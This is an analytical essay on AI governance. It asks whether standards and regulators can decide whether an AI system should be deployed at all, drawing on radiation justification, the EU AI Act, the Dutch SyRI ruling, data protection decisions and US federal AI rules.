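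*ISO/IEC Guide 51*, which advises committees on safety, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as risk that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society". Contexts and values differ, so a committee writing for the whole world has no single level of tolerable risk to specify.

The drafting rules in the Directives also limit what a committee can forbid. A scope clause defines the subject of a standard, the aspects it covers and the limits of where it applies, but it may not contain requirements, so a committee couldn't use it to forbid welfare scoring. The committee would have to write a separate requirement, and the Directives allow only requirements that somebody can verify. They warn against phrases such as "sufficiently strong" because two inspectors could read them differently, and "sufficiently worthwhile" would be even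 harder to apply consistently. An auditor can check in an hour whether the city has a signed impact assessment, but could spend months deciding whether the city was right to want the model, and a second auditor might disagree.

The weak step is the move from "a general text can't contain the answer" to "a general text can't contain the question". A standard could require every organisation to:

- compare the proposed system with at least one alternative that doesn't use AI, and with doing nothing
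- write down, before testing, which results would lead it to refuse the system
- name the person who made the decision and had the power to refuse

An auditor in any country could verify all three from documents. ISO/IEC 42001 similarly requires an organisation to justify each control it leaves out. Guide 51 gives a reason to go further, because if society's values determine what is tolerable, an organisation that sets its own limit should at least have to show how it found out what those values are.

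A sceptical auditor would reply that organisations will treat this as paperwork, which can happen with any documentation requirement. The welfare office could write two paragraphs dismissing random checks, get the head of the project to sign them and pass the audit. The certificate might then make a bad decision look more respectable than it would have without one. But a weak comparison on file is easier to attack than no comparison, and a councillor or journalist who asked for the file would see that the office had never worked out what random checks would cost.

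### The European Commission's request

In the EU, these arguments have become a formal division of labour. The Commission sets out the current version in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The request covers ten areas:

- risk management
- the quality of datasets
- record-keeping through logs
- information for users
- human oversight
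- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment

The standards the Commission requested correspond to Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43 of the AI Act. The request does not mention Article 5, which contains the prohibitions, or Article 27, on assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights. The Commission does tell the committees to take account of other relevant parts of the Act, particularly Chapters I, IV and IX, but it does not single out Chapter II, which contains Article 5.

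Keeping the prohibitions away from the committees makes sense because legislators had already decided them. Legislators also made the latest additions, which ban AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent. Applying the prohibitions can still require technical judgement. A general image generator falls under the new ban only if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards, and the recitals to the European Union's amending regulation link adequacy to the state of the art.

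The omission of Article 27 matters more for the city. The article requires public bodies that use most kinds of high-risk system to assess, before first use, which groups the system will affect, how it could harm them and what to do if the harm occurs. The city would have to do this for the welfare model once the postponed rules apply in December 2027. The assessment requires an organisation that knows the applicants to consider them before deployment, but the Commission has requested no standard to help with it.

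Under the Commission's request, the standards must help to eliminate or minimise risks to fundamental rights, and CEN and CENELEC must gather expertise on the subject. But the Commission limits these risks to those that "arise from the design and development" of a system, in view of its intended purpose. It also defines accuracy as the system's ability to "perform the task for which it has been designed". A committee following these instructions would examine how well the welfare model finds suspicious applications, but would have no reason to consider whether that is the right task for it.

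The Commission doesn't present itself as neutral about deployment, either. The standards are meant to serve the Act's objective of fostering the "development, use, and uptake of AI" while ensuring a high level of protection, and to ensure that systems do not pose "unacceptable risks" to important public interests. This gives the committees some basis for writing a rule about when to stop. The standards must also cover every element of Article 9, including the duty to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, so the request gives the committees part of the deployment decision without calling it that.

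### Progress by late 2026

At the end of November 2026, EN 18286 was still the only standard known to give suppliers a presumption of conformity with part of the AI Act. The European Commission had considered ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose but judged it unsuitable because its overall objective and concept of risk differ from the Act's. The Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, while ISO/IEC 42001 defines it in relation to the organisation's objectives. The city should therefore not accept a supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that the supplier complies with Article 17.

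The other drafts are further behind. The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, went out for comment in the same month as the risk management draft and is planned for publication in January 2027. The logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, is planned for 30 May 2027. The Commission's 2025 request expires on 28 February 2027, so the logging standard would be three months too late unless the Commission extends or replaces the request.

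In October 2025, the standards bodies adopted exceptional measures to save time. If national members support a draft at the comment stage, the committee can publish it without a final vote. Comments from that stage then go into the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The shortcut is understandable, since the delay had become a serious problem and the comment stage remains open to everyone. But if a welfare charity pointed out that the risk management draft contained no rule for stopping, the committee could publish the standard first and consider the point afterwards.

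### Value judgements in committees

Before the Act became law, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the real rule-making would take place in standardisation. The draft's requirements were broad, and most companies would rather follow a standard than defend their own reading of the law. Private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights would therefore make choices that affect those rights, and the European Parliament would have no veto over the standards.

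In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt describe three ways committees could handle such choices. A committee could answer the hard questions itself, for example by deciding what counts as fair, but it lacks the democratic legitimacy to do so. It could write down only what people already agree on, as standards bodies have tended to do. That leaves the unresolved questions to the companies that build or use the systems, while the existence of a standard creates a false sense of safety. Laux and colleagues prefer a third course, in which standards require companies to run minimum tests and publish the results, so that people with the legitimacy to decide can do so locally.

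The Commission defends the present system mainly by pointing to public control at the start and end of the process. It writes the request, reviews each finished standard, and sends officials to JTC 21 as observers without a vote. The Parliament or a member state can also object once a standard has legal effect. These are real checks, and the Commission found several problems when it reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. However, the Commission decides what to do about an objection, which supports the point about the missing veto. It also says that it may not interfere in the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements.

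Under the checklist that the Commission uses for its reviews, a standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices" and also avoid interpreting the law. A committee can do both for most subjects, but probably not for acceptable risk. If it writes that a welfare model may wrongly flag at most 2% of applicants, it has interpreted "acceptable" and made a political decision. If it writes that the provider shall define an acceptable rate, the provider can choose 2% or 4%. A committee that declines to decide out of modesty therefore gives the decision to the provider, who has even less of a mandate and earns money from the sale.

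Publishing the evidence, as Laux and colleagues propose, is the city's most promising option. The supplier would have to disclose that the model wrongly flags 350 people a year, and the council could compare this with random checks or a better form. But the proposal doesn't oblige the council to look at the evidence. A legal duty to decide before deployment, backed by the supplier's published results, would be much stronger than either measure alone.

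More immediate reforms concern procedure. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in a letter to the Commission's president that finished harmonised standards form part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights, while the public can't see the committee's agendas, minutes or membership (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). The EU's top court has ruled that disclosing the finished texts serves an overriding public interest, but it has not ruled on the working papers. The Commission has since proposed a new standardisation regulation with further rules on transparency and inclusiveness, as Adach explains in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026) for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology. With better access, a welfare charity could find out who had argued against an upper limit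 on wrongful flags. To get that limit into the standard, it would still have to persuade a committee whose instructions concern how to build the model.

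## Rules that ask first whether an activity is justified

AI standards cover how to build a system. In radiation protection, before anyone works out how to shield a reactor or an X-ray machine, a government has to decide whether using it is worth exposing people to radiation. Specialists call this step justification, and it shows that technical rules can include the decision whether to go ahead.

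### The justification principle

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of experts, bases its advice on three principles, which it restated in *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection*. Under the first, justification, any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation "should do more good than harm". The second, optimisation, means keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable, given economic and social factors. The third sets limits on the dose that any one person may receive. These are separate tests, so even a dose far below the limit is unjustified if nobody benefits from it.

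The ICRP has no legal power, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), part of the United Nations system, includes the principles in its basic safety standards. Under those standards, governments or regulators should authorise only justified practices. The IAEA's guide *Justification of Practices Including Non Medical Human Imaging* advises them on how to decide whether a new type of practice is justified. An international standard can therefore include the question of whether an activity is justified without answering it for every case, but ISO/IEC 42001 includes neither the question nor any answers.

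The IAEA itself treats a few practices as unjustified, including the frivolous use of radiation in consumer products such as toys and jewellery, and X-raying people for art or publicity.

Britain put the principle into law with *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2004). A "practice" can be anything from generating nuclear power to X-raying a weld, and nobody may begin a new class of practice until the government has found it justified. The UK government (2019) explains in guidance with the same title that the benefit to individuals or society must outweigh the harm to health. The applicant must supply the evidence, including the economic, social and environmental effects and the consequences of dealing with any waste. A minister then consults nine regulators and agencies, decides, and publishes the reasons. The minister must be functionally separate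 from anyone who promotes or uses the practice.

After approval, anyone who wants to build still needs licences and permits, which apply the other two principles. Practices already under way before February 2018 can continue, but anybody may request a review if important new evidence appears. If the minister then finds the practice unjustified, people have to stop it by a set date, and those who ignore an official notice risk a fine or prison.

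The regulations ban the deliberate addition of radioactive material to toys and personal ornaments, so nobody has to measure the dose from a particular ring or weigh it against the buyer's enjoyment. Lawmakers have decided for the whole category, as they did with the prohibitions in the EU's AI Act.

For everything else, the test is vague. The government's guidance says that comparing benefits with harms is "likely to be subjective" in most cases. Even the ICRP (2023) has had a task group working to clarify what doing more good than harm means today and on what basis to judge it. No auditor could check this test consistently, but it is workable here because a minister applies it, gives reasons and answers to Parliament.

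A bigger weakness is that applicants don't have to compare their practice with alternatives. A minister who applied only the British test could approve the welfare model even if a clearer application form would do more good. Alternatives may matter later, because new evidence about another technique with the same objective is grounds for reviewing an existing practice.

### A refused gas meter

A UK government (2014) register, since extended to 2024, lists 25 applications. Applicants withdrew seven, and three have no recorded decision. In another eleven, ministers decided only whether the practice was new or already existed. A minister weighed the benefits against the harm in the remaining four, of which three succeeded and one failed.

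The refusal concerned a gas meter designed by Sentec, a company in Cambridge. The meter measured the flow of gas with a small piece of americium-241, the radioactive material found in many smoke detectors. It had no moving parts, so Sentec expected it to be cheap and to last about 20 years. Energy suppliers were about to replace around 23 million gas meters, so the potential market was large.

In January 2013, the Department of Energy and Climate Change (2013) published the minister's decision that the meter was not justified. The expected doses in normal use were very low, and Sentec had concluded that a leak was unlikely. But the americium would sit in flowing gas for two decades, and the minister's advisers worried that mercury in the gas could damage the material around it and cause a slow, unnoticed leak. Sentec had done no physical tests under those conditions. The minister therefore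 could not be confident that the benefits would outweigh the harm, and this uncertainty counted against the applicant.

Parts of this reasoning would apply well to AI. Sentec had cited the government's estimates of the benefits of smart meters. The way a meter measures gas doesn't in itself deliver those benefits, so the department counted only what this technology would add, such as lower costs and fewer repairs. In effect, it compared the technology with alternatives, though the rules don't require that. By the same reasoning, the supplier of the welfare model could take credit only for the model catching errors that investigators don't already catch.

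The department also noted that energy suppliers usually choose the gas meter, whereas people can choose their own smoke detectors. Welfare applicants would have as little choice about the model. Once the meters were in people's homes, other radiation rules would hardly apply, so the department could not rely on a later regulator to correct a mistake.

The decision may have been too cautious. Americium smoke detectors never had to pass the same justification test because they counted as an existing practice, and British households may have missed out on a cheaper meter. But Sentec was free to apply again with new evidence, and good results from a trial in real gas might have changed the decision.

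One refusal in twenty years also understates the effect of the rules, because some practices stopped without a refusal. In 2010 the Home Office determined that X-raying vehicles with people inside was not an existing practice, so two companies that wanted to do this would have needed a full justification decision. Neither appears again in the UK government's *Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation application register* (2013). In December 2025 the register gained a similar proposal from the Home Office itself, which wants to scan lorry cabs at ports with the driver inside.

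Another department will have to decide that application. The Home Office has been through this process before, when it proposed using X-rays to help assess the age of people whose age is in dispute. The Ministry of Justice found the practice justified in January 2024. The departments may be functionally separate, but their ministers sit in the same cabinet, so they are much less separate than a company and its regulator.

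### Routine approval for reactors

British ministers have found every reactor design they have ruled on to be justified. They approved two in 2010 and a third a few years later, and the UK government's *Nuclear justification approved for Rolls-Royce small modular reactor* (2026) announced the fourth approval in March 2026. Some opponents and some supporters of nuclear power criticize this record.

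Dorfman (2010), in *Why nuclear “Justification” isn’t enough*, complained that the government was about to decide on the first designs before it had resolved questions about reactor design, siting and waste. Dorfman also objected that Parliament could scrutinise the decision only after the minister had made it. In 2026 the minister again decided first, and both Houses then had to approve the regulations that put the decision into effect.

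*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, which John Fingleton led for the prime minister, instead recommended a law that would treat a nuclear project as justified once it had planning permission, a site licence or a sufficiently advanced design assessment (Fingleton, 2025). It describes justification decisions as often "high-level summaries of the benefits of nuclear power", accompanied by boilerplate. The process can add up to two years of work that other regulators later repeat, and each application costs the environment department about £750,000 and the developer up to the same amount. The United States, Canada, France and Japan have no separate justification step.

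Fingleton thinks it implausible that a reactor with planning permission and a licence would then fail justification. That is probably true, but asking whether the reactor is justified is not redundant if every later stage assumes the benefit without testing it. Planning decisions start from a national policy that Britain needs nuclear power, and licensing is mainly about safety. Fingleton's review also took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. Campaign groups in the ONR-NGO Forum (2025), which meets with the nuclear regulator, raised a similar objection with the review. They argued that justification exists partly to examine claims the review had presented as fact, such as that new reactors will improve energy security.

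The debate on the Rolls-Royce reactor shows how little the process now examines. According to *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the public consultation received 50 responses, and everyone who spoke in the House of Lords committee supported approval. One member asked how the cost of the electricity would compare with other sources, and another worried that the project would slow renewables. The minister replied that the government had weighed the reactor's economic benefits but decides on cost-effectiveness separately, as part of energy policy.

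All four applications have been approved, but this doesn't prove that approval is automatic, since companies rarely spend years on an application they expect to lose. Still, ministers are unlikely to refuse something their own government has already made national policy, and future refusals look even less likely. *Rolls‑Royce SMR receives positive justification decision*, Truman's article for the law firm Burges Salmon, explains that the government agreed with the intent of Fingleton's recommendation and plans a single application for all light water reactors.

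### Norway's test for genetically modified organisms

Norway's Gene Technology Act of 1993 sets a broader test. A genetically modified organism must be safe for health and the environment, but the authorities must also give considerable weight to whether its release would benefit society and promote sustainable development. They can therefore reject a safe product that serves no useful purpose. The Act's stated purpose includes ensuring that the production and use of these organisms are ethically justifiable. Regulations under the Act list points to consider, such as whether anyone needs the product, whether it would help solve a social problem and whether an alternative would do so better.

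Ethics has affected the advice the government receives. The Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board has objected to crops engineered to survive glufosinate, a weedkiller that Norway doesn't let its own farmers use. The Board argues, roughly, that Norway shouldn't benefit from farming abroad that it considers too harmful at home. Like the residents' objection to the welfare model, this objection applies even if nothing goes wrong.

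Norway has approved very little under the Act. The best-known exceptions are carnations with an altered colour, imported as cut flowers. The small number of approvals may reflect good judgement, or a test so demanding that companies seldom think it worth seeking approval.

### The no-action alternative in American law

American environmental review requires the comparison that British justification leaves out, but it doesn't require the agency to act on the result. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, federal agencies have to study the environmental effects of major projects and consider alternatives. Regulations from 1978 required one of these alternatives to be taking no action. An agency planning a road, for example, would describe the traffic, pollution and wildlife both with the road and without it. The agency could then build the road even if the comparison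 favoured leaving the land alone. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1989 that the Act requires agencies to make informed decisions but doesn't prohibit them from making unwise ones.

In 2023, Congress wrote the no-action alternative into the Act itself, but it also required agencies to analyse any negative environmental effects of not going ahead. That is reasonable for a project such as a wind farm, where doing nothing may mean burning more gas. Congress also limited the alternatives to those that are feasible and meet the purpose of the proposal. Doing nothing hardly ever meets that purpose, so this limit fits awkwardly with the no-action alternative.

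In 2025, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its regulations, leaving agencies to write their own procedures under the Act. The Supreme Court also told lower courts, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, to defer substantially to agencies on what their reviews cover. Agencies must still study the no-action alternative, but a lawsuit over a careless study is now less likely to succeed.

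There seems to be no reliable figure for how often agencies decide against a project after an environmental review. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found in 2014 that government-wide data on even the number of reviews were not readily available. Such decisions are probably uncommon, because an agency usually begins a review when it or an applicant already wants to build something. An agency that does refuse a project normally relies on a law other than the one requiring the review. In 2020, for example, the Army Corps of Engineers refused a permit for the Pebble mine in Alaska under laws that protect American waters. The environmental review informed that decision but could not have blocked the mine by itself.

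A rule like this would require the city to write down what would happen to fraud, costs and applicants if it didn't buy the model. The council would be better informed, and somebody could challenge the city for leaving out the comparison, but the city could still buy the model.

### IEEE 7000

IEEE 7000-2021 is a process standard for dealing with ethical concerns during design. An engineering team describes how people will use a system, works with the people it may affect to identify the values at stake, ranks those values and turns them into requirements. The team considers the likely benefits and harms, the effects on people's character and the duties people feel bound by.

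The process begins early enough to uncover a reason not to build the system. In the first workshop, welfare applicants could say they don't want a computer to score them at all. But the process is meant to produce requirements for a system, so the team might turn that objection into a requirement for clearer explanations of scores or easier appeals.

Sarah Spiekermann, who helped lead the work on the standard, goes further in her writing on value-based engineering, the method associated with it. She says companies should be ready to forgo a system if there are ethical grounds against it. This is the right commitment to ask for, but no threshold determines when a company has to honour it, so it works only if managers are willing to lose the sale.

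### Licensing proposals for AI

The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale have proposed something close to a justification requirement for AI. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024), they argue that regulators rely too heavily on acting after a system has hurt people. They would require the developer of a high-risk system to obtain a licence before deployment by proving that the system is secure, accurate, appropriate and correctable, doesn't discriminate or manipulate, and has a legitimate purpose.

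Moving the burden of proof to the developer would be a large change. The requirements about appropriateness and purpose matter most for the deployment decision, because they would let an agency refuse even an accurate welfare model. Most of the other requirements describe faults that a system must not have, so a useless system could meet them.

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a more mechanical procedure. An authority would score each deployment from 0 to 100 on five measures: risk, alignment with human goals and rules, externality (the effects on third parties), control and auditability. Each jurisdiction would set thresholds, written τ, for each field of use. The basic rule is to approve a deployment if

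min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ

where the letters stand for the five scores, with T for auditability. One score below its threshold is enough for a refusal, so excellent records can't make up for a missing off switch. In safety-critical fields, the lower end of each score's confidence interval also has to reach the threshold. If required evidence is missing, the authority refuses or passes the case to a person. An approved deployment receives a digitally signed certificate, which the authority can later suspend or revoke.

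Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, and externality as the size of the effects on others. Taken literally, the formula would pass a system only if it were dangerous enough. Presumably those two scales should run the other way, with 100 as the safest score.

None of the five scores measures benefit. Saparning compares the certificate to the approval of medicines, but a medicines regulator also wants evidence that the drug works. Under Saparning's rule, a safe, controllable and well-documented model for detecting welfare fraud would pass even if it found no more fraud than random checks. The proposal would create a power to refuse systems, but only those that are unsafe or hard to control.

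### When the benefits are unknown

A developer could object to any licensing rule by arguing that nobody knows a system's benefits before people use it. British ministers face the same difficulty with reactors and rely on forecasts. The problem with the gas meter was more specific, because Sentec lacked evidence that it could have gathered before selling anything.

The supplier of the welfare model could gather much of its evidence in advance too. It could run the model on last year's applications, which investigators have already decided, without delaying anyone's payments. This would show whether the model finds the errors investigators found, but not whether it finds those they missed. To learn that, the city would need a short trial in which investigators also checked a random sample of applications. An agency could license the trial for six months and specify beforehand what result would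 justify continuing.

The objection is stronger when the benefits depend on people finding new uses, which no trial can cover. A strict burden of proof would also stop some good systems, especially those from small companies that can't afford trials. Losing these systems is easier to accept when the possible harm is serious and falls on people who had no choice, so Malgieri and Pasquale are right to focus on high-risk systems.

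### When a model has no single purpose

A language model that writes code, drafts letters and ranks welfare applications has no single purpose to justify. The British guidance on radiation suggests a way to deal with this. Ministers justify a class of practice, whose uses should have broadly similar benefits and harms. If these differ substantially, one decision is unlikely to cover them all. A regulator could therefore decide whether anyone may use AI to rank welfare applications for investigation, whichever model they use, without ruling on the language model as a whole. Saparning's proposal also fits this approach, because the authority would approve a particular model, with its data, human oversight and controls, for use in a particular setting.

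But the answer can depend on how broadly the class is defined. If the class were "AI in public administration", the benefits of translation and appointment booking could justify the whole class, including welfare scoring. If it were one city's model, the regulator would receive hundreds of nearly identical applications and probably start approving them with boilerplate. Fingleton similarly complains that each reactor design has needed its own decision, while the maker of a new CT scanner doesn't have to prove that medical imaging is worthwhile.

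Licensing particular uses also does little about people who would never apply for a licence. If a general-purpose model can help somebody write malicious software, a criminal will use it for that without a licence. Once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can reliably take them back. To address harms like these, an authority would have to rule on the release of the model itself, and it could justify the release only by estimating the combined benefit of thousands of uses, many of which nobody has thought of yet. The city's welfare model is much easier to judge because the supplier already knows what it is for.

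## Public authorities that have stopped AI systems

AI licensing is still mostly a proposal, but public authorities have refused or stopped AI systems under other powers. Legislators have banned certain uses, a Dutch court ended a national system for detecting welfare fraud, and Amsterdam dropped a model very similar to the one in the welfare example. The cases differ in who decided, what test they applied and how long the decision lasted.

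### Article 5 of the AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited eight practices:

- manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in a way that causes significant harm
- scoring people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if this leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated context
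- predicting that somebody will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education
- using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- identifying people in public places in real time for law enforcement, for example with live facial recognition

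Better engineering doesn't exempt a system from these bans, so a supplier can't make software that reads employees' emotions lawful by making it more accurate. However, employers and schools may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition to look for missing people, trafficking victims and suspects in certain serious crimes, or to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. The police need a national law that permits this use and approval from a judge or an independent authority, though in an emergency the approval can come afterwards.

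Most of the bans cover specific situations in which somebody uses an otherwise lawful system for a forbidden practice, as Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, explains in its guidance, *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. A film studio could therefore study volunteers' reactions at a test screening with the same software that an employer may not use on staff.

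Article 5 probably wouldn't prohibit the city's welfare model, because it scores benefit applications using information relevant to the benefit. The model could become illegal social scoring if the supplier added unrelated information. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission gives the example of a welfare agency that estimates the likelihood of fraud from details such as the nationality of a person's spouse.

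Only legislation can change the prohibitions in Article 5, whereas the Commission can add uses to the high-risk list within limits. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) sets two conditions for reviewing the prohibitions. A new practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights without being covered by the current list, and other EU laws must leave a gap. Most member states that took part in a May 2025 consultation saw no need for changes, mainly because they had little experience with the existing bans.

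By early 2026, at least two EU member states disagreed about whether to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. In comments collected by the Council of the European Union, Ireland supported the ban. Finland objected that new prohibitions would complicate and delay the amending law, which was also supposed to postpone other duties before August.

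Legislators added both bans in July 2026, and they took effect on 2 December. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a person who uses an AI system breaks the new rules only if they intend to make such material with it. The European Union explains in the recitals that accidental results don't count. It also cites the widespread use of "nudification" apps as a reason for the change, so legislators banned these systems only after many people had been harmed.

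Enforcement has been slow. The bans had applied for 18 months when the rules on enforcing them took effect on 2 August 2026. The enforcers are the Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Member states were due to designate their authorities by August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of 27 national contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026. In August, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that people in Denmark still had no national route for complaints.

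Denmark was nevertheless quick to inspect companies. In September 2026, its Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited practices, in telemarketing among other industries. For the newest bans, the European Commission has sent information requests to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, but it did so under the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act. Companies that violate Article 5 of the AI Act can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No authority seems to have announced such a fine yet.

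A ban can have an effect without any fines, because some companies will have dropped a product or never started it, and nobody counts those cases. But EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, points out that companies can still export systems that are prohibited inside the EU.

### A facial recognition ban in New Orleans

City councils can both impose and reverse bans faster than the EU can. In December 2020, the New Orleans city council banned its police from using facial recognition. In July 2022, after a sharp rise in murders, the council allowed the police to use it again to investigate violent crime, with reports to the council on each search.

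Politico later examined about a year of those reports and found 15 completed searches. Nine produced no match, and three of the six matches were wrong. The numbers are small, but they give little support to the claim that the city had been missing an important tool.

In May 2025 the Washington Post reported that police officers had received live alerts from a private network of facial recognition cameras for two years, although the ordinance permitted only searches for particular suspects. The police chief had suspended the alerts a month earlier. The original ban had lasted about 19 months, and the limits that replaced it failed because the police could get live alerts from a private organisation without telling the council.

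### The judgment against SyRI

In the Netherlands, people went to court and stopped a system the government wanted to keep. SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, let public bodies combine their records to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. A law in force since 2014 allowed them to use 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts, education and benefits. The system compared the combined records with a risk model and flagged people for investigation. Officials used it in poorer neighbourhoods of a few cities.

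Several civil rights groups sued the state, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with private life only if this is necessary in a democratic society, and the court examined whether the legislation struck a "fair balance" between the benefit to society and the intrusion.

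The reasoning ran roughly as follows:

1. Fighting fraud is a legitimate and important aim, and the state may use new technology for it.
2. A state that does so has a special responsibility to strike the right balance, because the technology can intrude much further into people's lives than older methods.
3. The state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators. It argued that people would otherwise adapt their behaviour to avoid detection.
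4. The court therefore couldn't check how the system worked or whether it discriminated. That danger was real, since officials had only used it in so-called problem districts.
5. People did not automatically learn that the system had processed their data or reported them, so they could hardly defend themselves.
6. Legislation that allowed so much data to be combined with so few safeguards did not strike a fair balance.

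The court declared that the relevant provisions had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal. The court reached this decision without finding that SyRI was inaccurate or biased. As with the British gas meter, missing evidence counted against the party that wanted to go ahead.

Dutch law made this possible in two ways. Organisations can sue on behalf of a general interest, so no individual had to prove that SyRI had flagged them, which would have been nearly impossible given the secrecy. Dutch courts can also refuse to apply an act of parliament that violates a treaty, although they can't strike one down for violating the constitution.

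The judgment does not rule out similar systems, and the same court might accept one if the government published its model, informed the people it investigated and used less data. Since March 2025, another Dutch law has allowed several partnerships of public bodies to combine and analyse personal data, mainly to fight crime and fraud. Opponents call the law "Super SyRI", although it contains more safeguards.

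The judgment would be a strong argument against a supplier that kept secret how the city's welfare model scores people. It would be much less useful to residents who object to any scoring of people who ask for help, because the court accepted that the state may use such tools to look for fraud.

### Data protection authorities

EU data protection law, the GDPR, contains a procedure that can end in a refusal before anyone uses a system. It has four steps:

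1. An organisation that plans to process personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people must first carry out an impact assessment. This has to cover whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to its purpose, as well as the risks and the measures against them.
2. If the risk would still be high after those measures, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts. This is called prior consultation.
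3. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice if it thinks the plan would break the law, and can take another six for complex cases.
4. It can also use its other powers, which include a temporary or permanent ban on the processing.

This comes closer to a test for deployment than anything in ISO/IEC 42001, because a separate body with the power to refuse sees the plan in advance. But organisations seem to use this route rarely (there appears to be no EU-wide count), probably because they decide for themselves whether the remaining risk is high. If the city concludes that a second human check has reduced the risk of wrongful flags to medium, it doesn't have to consult anybody.

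A school in Skellefteå, Sweden, tested facial recognition for three weeks to record the attendance of 22 pupils. In August 2019, after the trial had ended, the data protection authority fined the municipality 200,000 kronor, partly because the school board's assessment was inadequate and the board had not consulted the authority first, as it should have.

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, reviewed a plan for facial recognition in schools before the system was in use. The region that includes Marseille and Nice wanted to install facial recognition gates at the entrances of two secondary schools, and sent the CNIL its impact assessment. In October 2019 the CNIL concluded that the gates were neither necessary nor proportionate, because the schools could control entry by less intrusive means such as badges. This opinion was advisory, but in February 2020 an administrative court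 in Marseille annulled the region's decision to run the experiment, after campaign groups and a teachers' union challenged it.

The comparison with badges matters most here. Even if the gates worked perfectly, the CNIL could still object to them because badges are simpler and would be enough. The same reasoning would favour the clearer application form over the welfare model, as the best-alternative rule did.

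Authorities can also halt a system that people are already using. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. It objected to the lack of information for users, of a legal basis for collecting training data, and of age checks. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding notices, a way to object to data processing, and a question about users' age.

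In other cases an authority finds a serious violation but leaves the system running. *Nytt om personvern* (2026), a column in the Nordic law journal *Lov&Data*, describes a January 2026 decision on Danish schools' use of Google Chromebooks. Denmark's authority stated that nobody can lawfully buy and start using a product that processes personal data unless they can establish what processing takes place. It still gave the 51 municipalities involved "serious criticism" instead of a ban. By then, pupils had relied on the laptops for years, and taking them away would have disrupted lessons.

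Secret services have separate supervisors, which can also stop an AI system. *Tilsyn stengte KI-system hos dansk politis e-tjeneste* (Støyva, 2026) reported in July 2026 that a supervisory body had closed an AI system at Denmark's police intelligence service after security problems were discovered. An inspector can establish that a system has security problems more easily than whether the service should have had the system at all.

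### American federal agencies

A 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, contains a rule under which agencies must stop their own AI systems. The memorandum, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, appears still to be in force, and OMB's more recent reporting instructions rely on it.

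The rule applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. Detecting fraud in government benefits is on the list of uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact, so a federal version of the welfare model would normally come under it. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document seven minimum practices for each such use:

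- testing before deployment
- an impact assessment
- continuing monitoring
- training for operators
- human oversight
- a way for affected people to appeal
- a way for users and the public to give feedback

If a particular use of AI doesn't comply, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". It must also stop if it can't properly reduce the risks.

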